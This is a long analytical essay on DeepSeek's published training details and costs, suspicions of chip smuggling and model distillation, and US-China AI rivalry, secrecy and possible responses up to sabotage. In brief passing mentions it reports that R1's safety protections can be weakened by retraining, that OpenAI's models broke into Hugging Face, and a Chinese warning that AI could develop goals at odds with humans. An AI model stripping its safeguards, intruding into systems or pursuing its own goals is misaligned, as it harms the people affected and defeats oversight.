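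V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. It contains many small networks, called experts, and saves computing by using only a few of them for each token. This means it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the number of layers (61), the number of experts in most of them (257), the learning rate at each stage and the amount of training text (14.8 trillion tokens). It also explains how DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which need less memory than the usual 16-bit ones. OpenAI withheld nearly all such details about GPT-4.

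Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how DeepSeek taught V3's base model to reason. They first trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, without showing it any examples of human reasoning. R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program checked them. Training then made the better answers more likely, according to the formula

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

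where r is an answer's reward and A is how strongly training favours it. If four of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then gets 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. During training, R1-Zero's score on an American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

For R1 itself, DeepSeek added more reinforcement learning and about 800,000 worked examples, three-quarters of them on reasoning. Guo and colleagues also warn that anyone who downloads the model can weaken its safety protections by retraining it.

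The main omission from DeepSeek's papers is the training data. DeepSeek describes V3's pretraining text as web pages and e-books but does not list the sources, so another laboratory can copy the method but not repeat the training exactly. This is one reason DeepSeek did badly on the 2025 transparency index despite publishing unusually detailed papers.

### The $5.6 million training cost

DeepSeek's most quoted disclosure is that V3 cost about $5.6 million to train. DeepSeek calculated this by multiplying the hours its chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the first American export limits. The company gave the equivalent figures for R1 in a revised paper, which *Nature* published later in 2025.

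| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: later training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| V3: total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1: training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: producing worked examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| R1: total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

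R1's $294,000 is the cost of turning an existing base model, V3, into a reasoning model. Including the cost of V3 brings the total to about $5.9 million.

Even that is much less than DeepSeek spent. The V3 report says its figure covers only the official training run, not earlier research and smaller experiments. Because the figure is based on a rental price for chips, it also leaves out researchers' salaries. Buying the 2,048 H800s in the cluster DeepSeek used would have cost $61 million at an illustrative $30,000 each. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from an early model in the R1 series, whose development cost is presumably not in V3's total. The R1 figures leave out trials that DeepSeek ran on a smaller model using older A100 chips.

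DeepSeek published enough detail for outsiders to check whether the V3 figure is plausible. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. For V3 that is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Over 2.664 million chip-hours, this is about 340 trillion operations a second per chip. An H800 can do nearly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the reported figure requires only about 17% of the chips' top speed.

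DeepSeek could therefore have done the final run on the chips it declared. The calculation can't show how many earlier runs failed, or whether DeepSeek owned other chips it didn't mention.

### The reactions of January 2025

Nvidia's shares fell by about 17% on 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, as investors wondered whether AI companies would need so many chips. The V3 report, which gave a cost of $5.6 million and listed what that figure excluded, had been public for about a month. The figure covered only the rent for one training run, so it was not comparable with an American company's whole budget, which paid for a research programme.

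Sam Altman called R1 impressive and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. OpenAI was speeding up in response to published work that anyone could test. It also said it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*). Outsiders could not see the evidence behind this accusation.

R1 may have surprised American intelligence agencies too. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) quotes The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, which reported that senior policymakers in both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise. The Cipher Brief took this to suggest that the agencies had not warned them, but an agency may have written a warning that the policymakers did not read.

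DeepSeek had published papers on its work, but the Americans seem to have overlooked their importance. Flerov, by contrast, had noticed that papers on fission were missing. A government can miss a rival's programme that is not secret, especially if it judges progress mainly by counting chips. AI Frontiers argues that governments should also watch for new algorithms and more efficient ways of learning from data, which DeepSeek's developers credited for part of their success.

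People in the American debate about export controls drew opposite conclusions from the same papers. Some argued that the controls had failed because DeepSeek had trained a strong model on weakened chips. But Nvidia could legally sell those chips, called H800s, to China until the United States tightened its rules in October 2023. V3 therefore shows what DeepSeek could do under the looser rules, but is poor evidence of how it would have fared without the chips.

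### Why DeepSeek publishes

Guo and colleagues write that DeepSeek released smaller versions of R1 to give more people access to powerful AI that uses less energy, and to help researchers study long chains of reasoning. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave more self-interested reasons for openness in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. He said that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage when technology changes quickly, and that the company's lasting strength was its staff and what they had learned. He added that technical people find it rewarding when others build on their work, so openness helps attract them.

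This matches Bostrom's point that publication helps a company recruit, and is consistent with Mladenovic and colleagues' model, in which developers well behind the leader gain most from opening their work. Releasing weights may help DeepSeek especially abroad, because a foreign company that won't send its data to a Chinese service can run the model on its own computers.

State approval may be another reason for DeepSeek's openness. The Chinese government can require companies to assist it, so DeepSeek could hardly keep releasing models if the authorities objected. But the releases alone can't show whether the state encouraged them or merely allowed them.

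These explanations would be easier to tell apart if DeepSeek took the lead. If it had published mainly because it was behind, it would then have reason to stop, but if it had published to attract researchers, it would still have reason to release papers, though perhaps not weights.

### The suspicion about chips

In December 2025 the technology outlet The Information reported that DeepSeek had developed its new model with thousands of Nvidia chips that others had dismantled abroad and smuggled into China. DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment. Nvidia told the outlet it had seen no evidence of such smuggling and called the idea "far-fetched", according to Head Topics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*.

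The following February, according to Deccan Herald's *China’s DeepSeek Trains AI on Nvidia Blackwell Chip Despite US Export Ban*, a senior Trump administration official made the more specific claim that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced chips at the time, probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of this before releasing the model, but would not say how the government got this information. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not immediately reply. The Chinese embassy criticised America's "expansive use of export controls" without addressing the claim about Blackwells.

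Public evidence came in November 2026 from Unemployment Labs, a research organisation led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue. Before training, a computer fills a model with random starting weights. The pattern of these numbers depends partly on the type of chip that generates them, and traces of it survive training. Researchers can therefore look for these traces in a company's published weights.

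Barik reports in *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips* that Unemployment Labs found Blackwell patterns in six models from four Chinese companies, including both versions of DeepSeek V4. The lab had tested its method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their chips, and the method was right every time. It had also reproduced the patterns of two of the Chinese models on Blackwell chips.

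A perfect score on 24 tests is good evidence, but a method that was wrong 12% of the time would have about a 5% chance of getting one. The method is unlikely to be wrong about all six Chinese models unless something they have in common misleads it. Earlier models from the same companies had patterns from Hopper, the generation before Blackwell. That is consistent with DeepSeek's account of V3, since the H800 is a Hopper chip. However, the H100, which the United States had barred from China, is also a Hopper chip.

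DePue wrote on X that he had "conclusive forensic evidence" that the companies built their newest models on Blackwells, according to Blaze Media's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026). His claim goes further than the study's findings. As Barik explains, the pattern identifies the chip that produced the starting weights, which may not be the chip that did the training. Most developers probably use the same cluster for both, so training on Blackwells is the most likely explanation, but the study could not confirm this or establish where the chips were.

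The location matters because, until November 2026, American rules restricted where chips were shipped but not who used them. A Chinese company could legally rent Blackwells in Malaysia over the internet, as The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* explains. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot AI, another of the four companies, had used advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.

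| Possible explanation for the pattern in DeepSeek V4 | Position under American export rules at the time | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek rented Blackwells abroad | Generally legal | The data centre's customer records and payments |
| DeepSeek used Blackwells inside China | The export would have broken the rules | Serial numbers, or an inspection of the site in Inner Mongolia |
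| DeepSeek made only the starting weights on Blackwells | Depends on where the chips were | Records of the whole training run |

Smuggling does happen. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed its chips were being smuggled. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have* describes about six American prosecutions and a Taiwanese case over 74 servers worth about $40 million. If each server held eight chips, that case involved 592 chips. Unemployment Labs estimated that five of the Chinese training runs together needed about 12,000 Blackwells (range 7,000 to 22,000). Smugglers would have had to work on a much larger scale to supply all five runs, so rented chips are a serious alternative.

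### The suspicion about distillation

DeepSeek openly used distillation, a common technique, to train smaller models on R1's answers, starting from models that Alibaba and Meta had released. The complaint against DeepSeek is that it distilled American companies' models in violation of their terms of service.

OpenAI repeated the accusation in a February 2026 memo to a congressional committee on China, alleging that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on over 16 million exchanges with Claude. When Liu reported this, DeepSeek had not commented publicly on OpenAI's allegations.

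If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, they would add up to about 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. They could matter much more in later training, because DeepSeek used only 800,000 worked examples at that stage for R1. But Anthropic's total covers three companies, so it does not measure how much DeepSeek took.

The closest DeepSeek has come to a reply is in the supplement to the revised R1 paper. Guo and colleagues write that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly. They say DeepSeek did not deliberately add text generated by OpenAI's models in the last phase of pretraining. If that is true, familiar phrases and other signs of ChatGPT's influence in V3 are weak evidence of copying, because they could have come from the open web.

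The denial covers pretraining, but the accusers are also concerned with later training. Guo and colleagues say the reasoning examples used at that stage came mostly from DeepSeek's own models, but outsiders cannot inspect the full set. The R1-Zero experiment is better evidence in DeepSeek's favour, because the model's mathematics score rose fivefold when a program rewarded correct answers, with no other model supplying the reasoning. However, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that V3's pretraining text already contained a lot of reasoning, some of which American models may have written.

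The American government later supported the companies' accusations. In April 2026 the White House accused China of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract information from American models, according to Mint. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, accused six Chinese companies of distillation. The six include DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to Moon (2026) in *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. China has long denied accusations of espionage.

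If the three agencies relied on reports from OpenAI and Anthropic rather than evidence of their own, their accusation adds little to what those companies had already alleged. By October Anthropic had attributed campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese laboratories. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither Anthropic's figures nor the agencies' advisory measured how much distillation had contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

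Anthropic also has an interest in the dispute, because it competes with these companies and has long supported export controls. It argued that distillation on this scale needs advanced chips, so the campaigns strengthened the case for restricting chip exports. That is partly right, since training on copied answers takes chips. But copying also lets a company skip some of the research and experiments that would otherwise need chips, which makes the controls less effective.

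An independent examiner could do much to settle the matter by comparing Anthropic's account records with DeepSeek's training data, but DeepSeek is unlikely to allow that. Without its cooperation, an American company could give suspicious accounts harmless but distinctive answers and see whether a later Chinese model repeated them. A match would show that the copied answers had reached the model, but not how much they had improved it.

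### Published work or suspicion

The American responses differ in how much of their basis outsiders could check.

| Response | Main basis | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in Nvidia's shares, January 2025 | DeepSeek's published costs and results | Yes, though the cost was easy to misread |
| OpenAI's plan to bring releases forward | R1's performance | Yes |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's complaints about copying | The companies' own evidence, such as account records | No |
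| The official's claim about Blackwells, February 2026 | Undisclosed government information | Not at the time |
| Unemployment Labs' study, November 2026 | Published weights | Yes, by repeating the analysis |
| New limits on chip exports to Southeast Asia, November 2026 | Smuggling through those countries | In part, through court cases |

Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* explains that the new export rule requires licences for shipments to five more countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, to stop chips being smuggled into China. The rule has little to do with anything DeepSeek published. The same US administration had approved the sale of nearly 900,000 less advanced chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, so it was not treating every Chinese AI company's access to American chips as an emergency.

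### DeepSeek V4 and other Chinese models

DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026 under a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell it, as Vultr's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* records. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion at a time, according to NVIDIA. The smaller version, V4-Flash, has 284 billion and uses 13 billion at a time.

DeepSeek may have been less open about some of its hardware. It named the chips behind V3 and R1, and many reports say it has also trained models on Ascend chips from the Chinese company Huawei. But Hugging Face's *ai hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, a 2026 analysis of the platform's 4,000 most downloaded models, found no mention of Ascend in DeepSeek's documents. The reports may be wrong, or DeepSeek may have left the chips out of its documents.

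Other Chinese companies continued to release strong models in 2026. Unemployment Labs could examine Moonshot's Kimi K3, MiniMax-M3 and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash only because their developers had published the weights. Alibaba has published the weights of many of its Qwen models but withheld those of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025. Outsiders can't tell whether any of these companies has a stronger model that it uses only internally, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

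China appears to guard its researchers more closely than their papers. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. The Information reported that some DeepSeek staff had to hand over their passports. If these reports are right, the restrictions protect experience and judgement that papers convey poorly. DeepMind uses garden leave to try to keep the same kind of knowledge from competitors.

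The study of V4 gives Chinese companies a new reason to be careful about what they release, because published weights may reveal that a company used restricted chips. Such a company could keep its weights private, or generate the starting weights on a different kind of chip, which would cost very little. If companies choose the second option, outsiders will still get the models but will lose the best public evidence of how they were made.

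## The United States and China: proposals for national projects and what each side infers

In November 2024, a month before DeepSeek released V3, an official commission advised Congress to start a national race for AGI. It based this advice on a belief about what the Chinese state wanted, which was broader than the later accusations about DeepSeek's chips and data.

### The commission's proposal

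The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, suggested multiyear government contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also suggested that the defence secretary give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority in an American system that makes suppliers fill important defence orders first. Neither step requires secrecy, and the proposal is closer to urgent government purchasing than to the closed military programme its name suggests.

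It defined AGI as systems that are "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only equalled people would meet the first part of this definition but not the second, so Congress would have trouble telling when the project had succeeded.

The commission's evidence about China mostly concerned the state's ambitions. The commission described heavy government investment, tightening Party control over research, and a history of national technology programmes going back to the one that produced China's first atomic bomb in 1964. It said China was advancing rapidly in AI and developing it for military uses such as unmanned systems and decision-making. But it found that the United States led in AI models, advanced chips and total computing power, and that China was having "mixed success".

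This supports the claim that China wanted to lead the world in AI, which its government had said publicly, but it does not show that China had a project to build AGI. The commission's 793-page annual report mentions AGI only a few times, always in connection with the proposed American race. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, nevertheless told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Critics also noticed basic errors in the report, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed. These errors don't make the recommendation wrong, but they suggest that nobody with much technical knowledge checked the text.

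Another commissioner, Michael Kuiken, gave a different reason in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). He said AGI seemed to be the direction "everyone is headed" and that it was critical for the United States to be the first mover. That argument does not depend on Beijing having an AGI project, so evidence about Beijing's plans could not weaken it.

Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, a summary of a Foreign Policy essay, compares American fears about AI with the US Air Force's overestimate of Soviet missiles in the 1950s. The Air Force had good reason to study how many missiles Soviet factories could produce, but its forecast assumed that the Soviet Union would build that many.

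Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans now make similar mistakes, confusing China's ambitions with achievements and its resources with useful capabilities. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry consumes almost two-thirds of it, and electricity can't replace missing chips. Some well-known researchers have returned to China from America, but of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

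Helberg's claim is better supported now than when he made it, if "China" means some Chinese companies. According to Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai (also called Zhipu), have recently discussed AGI in public. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". American companies have the same ambition, and few people would infer from it that the American government has a secret AGI project.

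### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025, a year after the commission's report, President Trump signed an executive order launching a national AI programme called the Genesis Mission. The order described the programme as comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project.

The order put the Department of Energy in charge. The department runs 17 national laboratories, including the ones that design American nuclear weapons. The department was to connect the laboratories' supercomputers and the government's scientific data in a single platform, then use it to train AI models for science and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate experiments. The order gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and new materials, and 270 days to show the platform working on at least one. In December 2025 the department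 announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The government kept the original Manhattan Project secret, but it announced the Genesis Mission's existence, purpose, deadlines and main partners. The mission's stated goal is faster scientific discovery, not AGI as the commission proposed.

Foreign observers may still be suspicious. A platform that serves weapons laboratories will hold some classified data, and a government could hide a more ambitious project inside a public one. A Chinese analyst who reads the order learns that the programme exists but can't tell how much of the work the order leaves out. The comparison with the Manhattan Project gives observers another reason for suspicion, since that project produced a weapon. Trump presumably chose the comparison to impress Americans with the scale of the effort.

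### What outsiders know about Chinese state direction

Outsiders know less about the equivalent Chinese bodies. Buckley and Barnes of The New York Times describe one of them, the Communist Party's Central Science and Technology Commission. Xi Jinping, China's leader, created it in 2023, soon after the United States began banning exports of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China. The commission ranks above the ministries, and its head, Ding Xuexiang, is one of the seven members of the Party's highest committee. It does not publish its budgets or plans, and Chinese news reports rarely mention it.

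In November 2026, Buckley and Barnes also reported that the Ministry of State Security, China's main spy agency, had been running a campaign for at least two years to obtain advanced chips and gather intelligence about them. Some of their account comes from public documents, but the details of the campaign do not.

| Claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Xi told senior officials in January 2026 to "adopt extraordinary measures" to develop core technologies | The official text of his speech |
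| Chen Yixin, the security minister, wants to "deepen the struggle against blockades" | His own article in a Party journal, April 2026 |
| The Central Science and Technology Commission drives Xi's plans for technological leadership | A named former analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency |
| A team at the ministry leads the chip campaign and reports directly to Chen | Unnamed officials of foreign governments |
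| The campaign helps Chinese companies smuggle chips | Unnamed officials of foreign governments |

The unnamed officials include current and former staff of governments in Asia, Europe and the United States. That is better than having sources in only one country, but allied agencies share intelligence, so several officials may be repeating the same report. Governments that restrict chip exports also have an interest in showing that China evades the restrictions.

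Chen's published words are consistent with the officials' account but don't confirm it. He wrote of technologies that "cannot be obtained by asking, buying or pleading", which could equally be an argument for making them in China or for stealing them. Even if the officials' account is entirely correct, the campaign is weak evidence about any plans China has for AGI, because China needs advanced chips for almost any use of AI.

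Several analysts think China's main aims lie elsewhere. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this partly to government policy and partly to constraints on Chinese companies. According to Minval Politika, Beijing judges success mainly by how widely people and companies use AI. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 targets 70% penetration for AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030, though it is unclear what the percentages measure. The government hopes AI will raise industrial productivity, ease the problems of an ageing population and spread Chinese technical standards abroad.

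The plan is good evidence of what Beijing is doing openly but weak evidence against a secret project, which would not appear in a published plan. China's shortage of chips is somewhat better evidence against a large secret project. The chips it used would be unavailable for the government's adoption targets, so Beijing would have to sacrifice part of its announced policy.

### The Chinese account of American claims

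The Party's newspaper treats the American fear as largely manufactured. People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) argues that Americans inflate the threat to win lighter regulation for their own companies and export controls. It cites a Wired report by Taylor Lorenz that marketing firms working for a non-profit, Build American AI, offered influencers about $5,000 for each TikTok video presenting Chinese AI as a threat. The non-profit has links to a political fund whose donors include Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. The article groups this campaign with congressional hearings and the American intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which calls China the "most capable strategic competitor" in AI.

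The payments are evidence that parts of the American AI industry benefit from fear of China and will pay to spread it. They don't show that the intelligence assessment is wrong, because people also pay to promote true claims. People's Daily Online also has an interest, since the Chinese government wants the export controls lifted.

Other Chinese speakers accuse the United States of the ambition Americans attribute to China. At a conference in Malaysia in September 2026, Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, said Washington was "weaponising and militarising AI" and that China would "never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", according to ChinaTechNews' *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026). He probably meant that China would not let the United States dominate it, but an American who already believes China is racing could take the remark as a promise to race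 harder.

### When protection looks like preparation for attack

Anthropic, for example, limited access to Claude Mythos Preview as a precaution, to give software makers time to fix flaws. But in September, when Chen described the dangers AI posed to the Party's hold on power, he named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber among the new threats, Buckley and Barnes report. Chinese computers run much of the same software as American ones. A Chinese security official would know that American companies could use Mythos to find flaws in that software, but not which flaws they had found or whether they had told American spies.

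Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, reasons similarly about Chinese models. He called them "dangerous" and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier, according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). He also claimed that all AI-based attacks come from Chinese models, but this is wrong, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face that summer. If both governments believe that a stronger model is the best protection against the other's models, each will see the models the other builds for protection as a new danger.

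Secrecy increases suspicion of a hidden project, but how much depends on how secretive the country usually is. Suppose an American analyst gives a 20% chance that China has a secret AGI project, and then learns that the Central Science and Technology Commission hides its budgets. Party bodies seldom publish their budgets, so the analyst might put the chance of this secrecy at 95% if there is a project and 90% if there isn't. The estimate would then rise only to 21%.

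A Chinese analyst might start with the same 20% suspicion of an American bid for dominance and then see American companies move their best work to guarded government sites. Suppose the analyst thinks this move is 90% likely if there is a bid and 40% likely if there isn't, since the companies might only fear theft. The estimate then rises to 36%. The move is more alarming because American companies used to publish so much. The American government could say it was only guarding against spies, but it would say the same if it were making a bid for dominance.

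### A closed national project

The case for a closed project starts with the claim, made in Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, that AI far beyond human ability would give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only to that of nuclear weapons, and that dictators could use it for conquest. The essay predicts that China will become competitive once its leaders take AGI seriously, unless American laboratories greatly improve their security, and argues that every month of lead matters for safety. A government project could improve security by screening staff, guarding buildings and using intelligence agencies to look for spies. If it replaced the competing American companies, it would also end the race among them, and it could use part of its lead for safety work, as Bostrom hoped a leader would.

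The main objection is that announcing such a project could start the race it is meant to win. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that China gets 10 if neither country races to build AGI, 8 if only China does, 4 if both do, and 0 if only the United States does. If China thinks the United States will race with probability p, its expected payoff is 8 − 4p from racing and 10 − 10p from holding back, so racing is better once p is above one third. A Chinese government that puts the probability at 20% holds back. If an American announcement raises its estimate to 90%, it races, and might also threaten sabotage, although it would have preferred that neither country raced.

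Supporters can reply that China may already be racing, in which case the announcement would change little and the United States would risk the worst outcome by holding back. The dispute therefore depends largely on what China was doing before the announcement, about which the commission had little evidence. Export controls, company spending and political speeches could also push China's estimate above one third without any announcement. Starting the project in secret would avoid alarming China at first, but if China discovered it, American leaders would find it much harder to claim that their intentions were harmless.

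William Matthews, a researcher who specialises in China, takes the Chinese challenge seriously, but in *China is threatening America in the AI race* (2026) he warns the United States against encouraging Beijing to believe that the two countries are in an existential struggle.

The argument also depends on the size of the American lead. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China. Trump said in September 2026 that the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Epoch AI estimates cited by Minval Politika put the best Chinese models only a few months behind. If the government insists on staying six months ahead, developers can pause for a year with an 18-month lead, but for only one month with a seven-month lead.

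Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it felt safe to slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Chinese models had scored below American ones for a year, but some Americans still feared that China had a hidden advantage that the tests missed. Better test results can't do much to reassure people who believe this. They will want a larger lead, and the policies that would produce one, such as stricter export controls, give Beijing more reason to fear American intentions.

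### Keeping secrets from a foreign state

A closed project also has to guard against spying. In the autumn of 2026 American officials alleged that Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, had worked with the Ministry of State Security to spy on Jensen Huang while he was Nvidia's chief executive. She has not responded to requests for comment, and China calls the espionage claims "pure fabrication". The American government is also investigating whether Megaspeed, the Singapore company she founded, smuggled chips into China. Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and rented computing power to Chinese businesses.

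The New York Times also reported that Megaspeed, through the Chinese company Alibaba, might have helped a laboratory with links to China's military. Alibaba says any suggestion that it provides services to the military is "groundless". As Buckley and Barnes summarise them, the allegations concern chips and an executive, not the theft of a model or a training method.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that all the leading American AI laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has spies or some other secret access there. Outsiders can hardly test this, because a company that catches a spy has reasons to keep quiet, and nobody knows about the spies who haven't been caught. The claim is plausible, because the laboratories hold valuable secrets and hire internationally, and because an outside examiner found weaknesses even in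 Anthropic's internal security in three weeks. But even if the claim is true, a spy who can read internal messages can't necessarily copy a model's weights.

Secrets are also harder to keep when more people know them. If each person with access to a secret has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing it on, the chance that at least one of them does is about 10% with 100 people and 63% with 1,000. A closed project could therefore protect a few secrets by telling very few people, but it would struggle to protect general knowledge of how to train a model, which hundreds of engineers need to do their jobs. The Manhattan Project had military guards and censors, yet spies still passed on the design of the plutonium bomb.

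Secrecy will therefore probably delay a determined foreign state rather than stop it. A short delay may be enough to keep a lead if progress is fast, since a stolen method loses value once its owner has a better one. If secrets leak quickly, a closed project would give a government a smaller lead but could still cause just as much suspicion.

Spying can sometimes reassure the side that does it. A reliable agent in Heisenberg's project could have told American leaders how small it was, and they might have worried less about a German bomb. A Chinese agent who found that an American company was being secretive only to protect its software could correct a false alarm in Beijing, though a government that fears deception may not believe a reassuring report.

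### Talks and statements in late 2026

Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. A White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, which Trump prefers to call super intelligence. As part of the dialogue, the two governments committed to another exchange by November.

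They also committed to setting up the channel, but InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House did not give a starting date, define which incidents would count or say what information each side would share. A government could keep to the agreement without reporting anything. The first useful evidence will come when one side reports an embarrassing incident that it could have hidden.

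Trump also limited how much the two countries would share. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to CBS News.

ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that before the next meeting, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, and that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". His statement was not binding. If the exchange takes place and both countries adopt some of the same tests, each will find it easier to interpret the other's published results, but neither will learn anything about models the other has not disclosed.

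On 19 November the two leaders met again at a summit of Asian and Pacific countries in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and AI should not act alone in major military operations. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported more generally that Xi had urged the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

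Without a text, neither military has a published rule to follow, and an officer who approves each of a machine's recommendations in a few seconds is still "involved" in the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations without clear limits on which decisions must stay with humans.

Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails" for AI, without saying what they would be. He also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he had opposed global rules that could constrain AI at the summit the day before. Opposing global rules doesn't rule out guardrails between two countries. But a Chinese official deciding whether to believe in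 American restraint would probably give more weight to the remark about winning, because it matches what the American government has been doing.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy quoted by jacquesthibs, considers this the strongest language about such a danger in such an authoritative Chinese publication. Only two months earlier, The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) had described Beijing as dismissing similar American warnings as "fearmongering".

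The article contains no commitments and does not call for slower development, and some readers take it as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy. It is still more informative than a remark to a foreign visitor, because the Party uses *Qiushi* to explain its thinking to its own officials.

Other influential Chinese figures oppose a general slowdown. sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ* reports a speech by Gao Wen, who sits on a committee that advises the Chinese government on AI strategy. He said development comes first, and restrictions should apply only to systems that might exceed the limits of their design or change their own goals.

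## Sabotage as a response to a suspected secret project, and whether one could be found

The United States and China have so far responded to their suspicions of each other with spying, export controls, higher spending and talks. A government that believed a rival was secretly close to a decisive advance in AI would have harsher options. The table lists the main responses, roughly ordered by the harm they would do if the suspicion were wrong.

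| Response | Example | If there is no secret project | If there is one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Satellite images, spies, tests of published weights | Little harm, unless the rival discovers the spying | The state learns more, but the project continues |
| Ask | A question through the channel for AI incidents agreed in September 2026 | The state may not believe an honest denial | The rival can lie |
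| Disclose its own position | OpenAI's loss curve | The rival may relax, or may speed up | The hidden project learns how far it has to go |
| Negotiate | The American and Chinese dialogue on AI | Both sides lose some freedom | The rival may sign and cheat |
| Race | The American atomic bomb | The state may start the race it feared | The state may keep up, but with less time for safety |
| Restrict supplies | Limits on chip exports | Trade suffers and the rival becomes more suspicious | The project slows, unless it already has its chips |
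| Sabotage | The attacks on Norsk Hydro | The state has attacked a harmless target | The project loses time, and the rival may retaliate |

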